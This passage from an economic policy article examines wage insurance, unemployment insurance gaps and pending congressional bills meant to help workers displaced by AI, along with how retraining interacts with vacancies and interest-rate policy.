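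Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, measured the effect of wage insurance by comparing workers who had lost their jobs just before turning 50 with those who had lost them just after. Their data covered 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Because the rules for disability insurance also change at 50, they made the same comparison among workers whose petitions the government had denied and subtracted that difference from the first.

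Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but the effect disappeared after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000, or 26 percent, more than they otherwise would have, not counting the subsidy. They earned more mainly because they went back to work about three months sooner. The added tax revenue and the savings on unemployment benefits more than covered the program's cost.

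This result is the most encouraging, especially if long unemployment does lasting damage. However, eligible workers were no more likely than others to change industries, so wage insurance may return people to fields that AI is about to disrupt again. A $10,000 limit would also do little for a programmer whose pay fell from $150,000 to $90,000. The evidence that people have lost jobs to AI is strongest for those in their early twenties, many of whom have no previous wage to insure.

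A much larger program might work less well. In Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), the same three economists warn that employers might offer lower wages if they knew many applicants would receive a subsidy.

### What unemployment insurance does and whom it misses

A laid-off worker can already claim unemployment insurance, usually for up to 26 weeks, without proving that AI caused the layoff. The benefits help workers pay their rent and also support total demand. In the earlier example, a company's staff lost $30 million in pay and cut their spending by $27 million. If benefits replaced half of the lost pay, their spending would fall by only $13.5 million. Total payments rise as more people claim, even before officials know whether the unemployment is structural or cyclical.

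Benefits do not entirely avoid Cook's tradeoff. If the government borrows to pay them when the economy has no slack, the extra spending can raise prices, and the FOMC may have to keep interest rates higher. But benefits mostly replace spending that would otherwise have been lost, and a tax on those who gain from AI could partly offset any spending they add.

The larger problem is that unemployment insurance leaves some people out. The table applies the usual rules to four people and assumes that the government has extended the trade program's wage insurance to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

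| | Unemployment insurance | Wage insurance | Federal job counseling or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer aged 52, laid off and now in a lower-paid job | Only while she was out of work | Yes, for up to two years | Possible |
| Claims clerk aged 35, out of work for eight months | Usually ends after 26 weeks | No, because he is under 50 | Possible |
| Freelance translator who has lost her clients | Usually none | No | Possible |
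| Graduate who has never had a job | None | No | Possible |

In November, 1.9 million people had been unemployed for longer than 26 weeks, the usual maximum for unemployment insurance. People who find work sooner can also lose a great deal. According to the Chicago Fed's *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, most of displaced workers' losses come from lower pay in their next job, which unemployment insurance does not cover. The article also concluded that federal training budgets were too small to offset much of this loss.

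### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced a series of bills to protect workers from AI, many of them for training, CBS News reported in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). None of the bills described here has become law.

One of the most detailed proposals is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft with three Democratic colleagues on October 23, according to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The draft would strengthen unemployment insurance for everyone and create a jobseeker's allowance for people it doesn't cover, including gig workers. The allowance might also help graduates who have never worked, depending on the rules.

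The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. Workers would receive at least 75 percent of their average weekly earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum of no less than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. In a state where that wage is $1,400, someone who had earned $1,000 a week would get at least $750, but a programmer who had earned $2,900 might get only about $930, or a third of her old pay. States would have until January 2028 to comply.

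The draft would also pay "Transition Wages" to people who retrain after losing a job to technological change. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, writes that this support would last up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites a Roll Call report that it could last two years. As with the trade program, officials would have to decide whose job loss qualified.

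Blake also reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. This would help in a deep recession, but the rate in the earlier example of AI unemployment is only 6.3 percent. People displaced while the economy was growing strongly might never qualify for the full 52 weeks.

Wyden has separately proposed an excise tax on data-center operators and an end to some of their tax breaks, to raise money for displaced workers. If the tax were large enough to slow construction, it could also ease the shortage of electricians and power. Cook has called interest rates too blunt a tool for narrow sectors, but a tax can apply to data centers alone. The tax might, however, delay AI's productivity gains.

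The *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, would tax large technology companies to pay for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. In August, Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced a bill to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI, as his office announced in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

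Two senators, one from each party, want the government to take a smaller step and collect better data on AI and work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Such data could help officials tell structural unemployment from unemployment caused by weak demand.

Blake thought Wyden's bill might struggle to pass because Republicans control the Finance Committee. Time is also short, since its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January.

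### Why retraining needs vacancies

Suppose builders in a city have 200 vacancies for electricians and a local college trains 1,000 former programmers to do the work. Unless the builders take on more projects, most of the new electricians will stay unemployed or take jobs that other electricians would have had. Lower interest rates would give builders more projects, but without the training, the same rate cut would mostly raise the pay of existing electricians, as in Cook's argument. Training and a rate cut together would put more people to work with less inflation than the rate cut alone.

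The result is similar under the balanced-approach rule. In case B, unemployment is 6.3 percent, the natural rate is 5.8 percent and the interest rate under the rule is 3.5 percent. If training and job counseling lowered the natural rate to 5 percent, the gap between unemployment and the natural rate would widen from 0.5 to 1.3 points, and the interest rate under the rule would fall to 1.9 percent. Successful retraining would therefore give the FOMC a reason to cut rates, but unemployment would stay at 6.3 percent until employers hired the people who had retrained.

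Lowering the natural rate of unemployment by 0.8 points would require preparing about 1.4 million people for jobs they could not do before. At the pace of the trade program in the mid-2000s, that would take more than 27 years. Congress would therefore have to build a much larger training system, preferably before unemployment rose. In a slump, people give up less pay to train, but they also have fewer jobs to apply for afterward.

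The government could also create jobs itself. Senator Chris Van Hollen's Ready to Work Act would fund temporary paid jobs for the long-term unemployed (Brown, 2026, *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*). Unlike a rate cut, such a program could offer work that former programmers and clerks can already do, so it would compete less for scarce electricians. Congress would still have to fund it, and its workers would have to find other work when the jobs ended.
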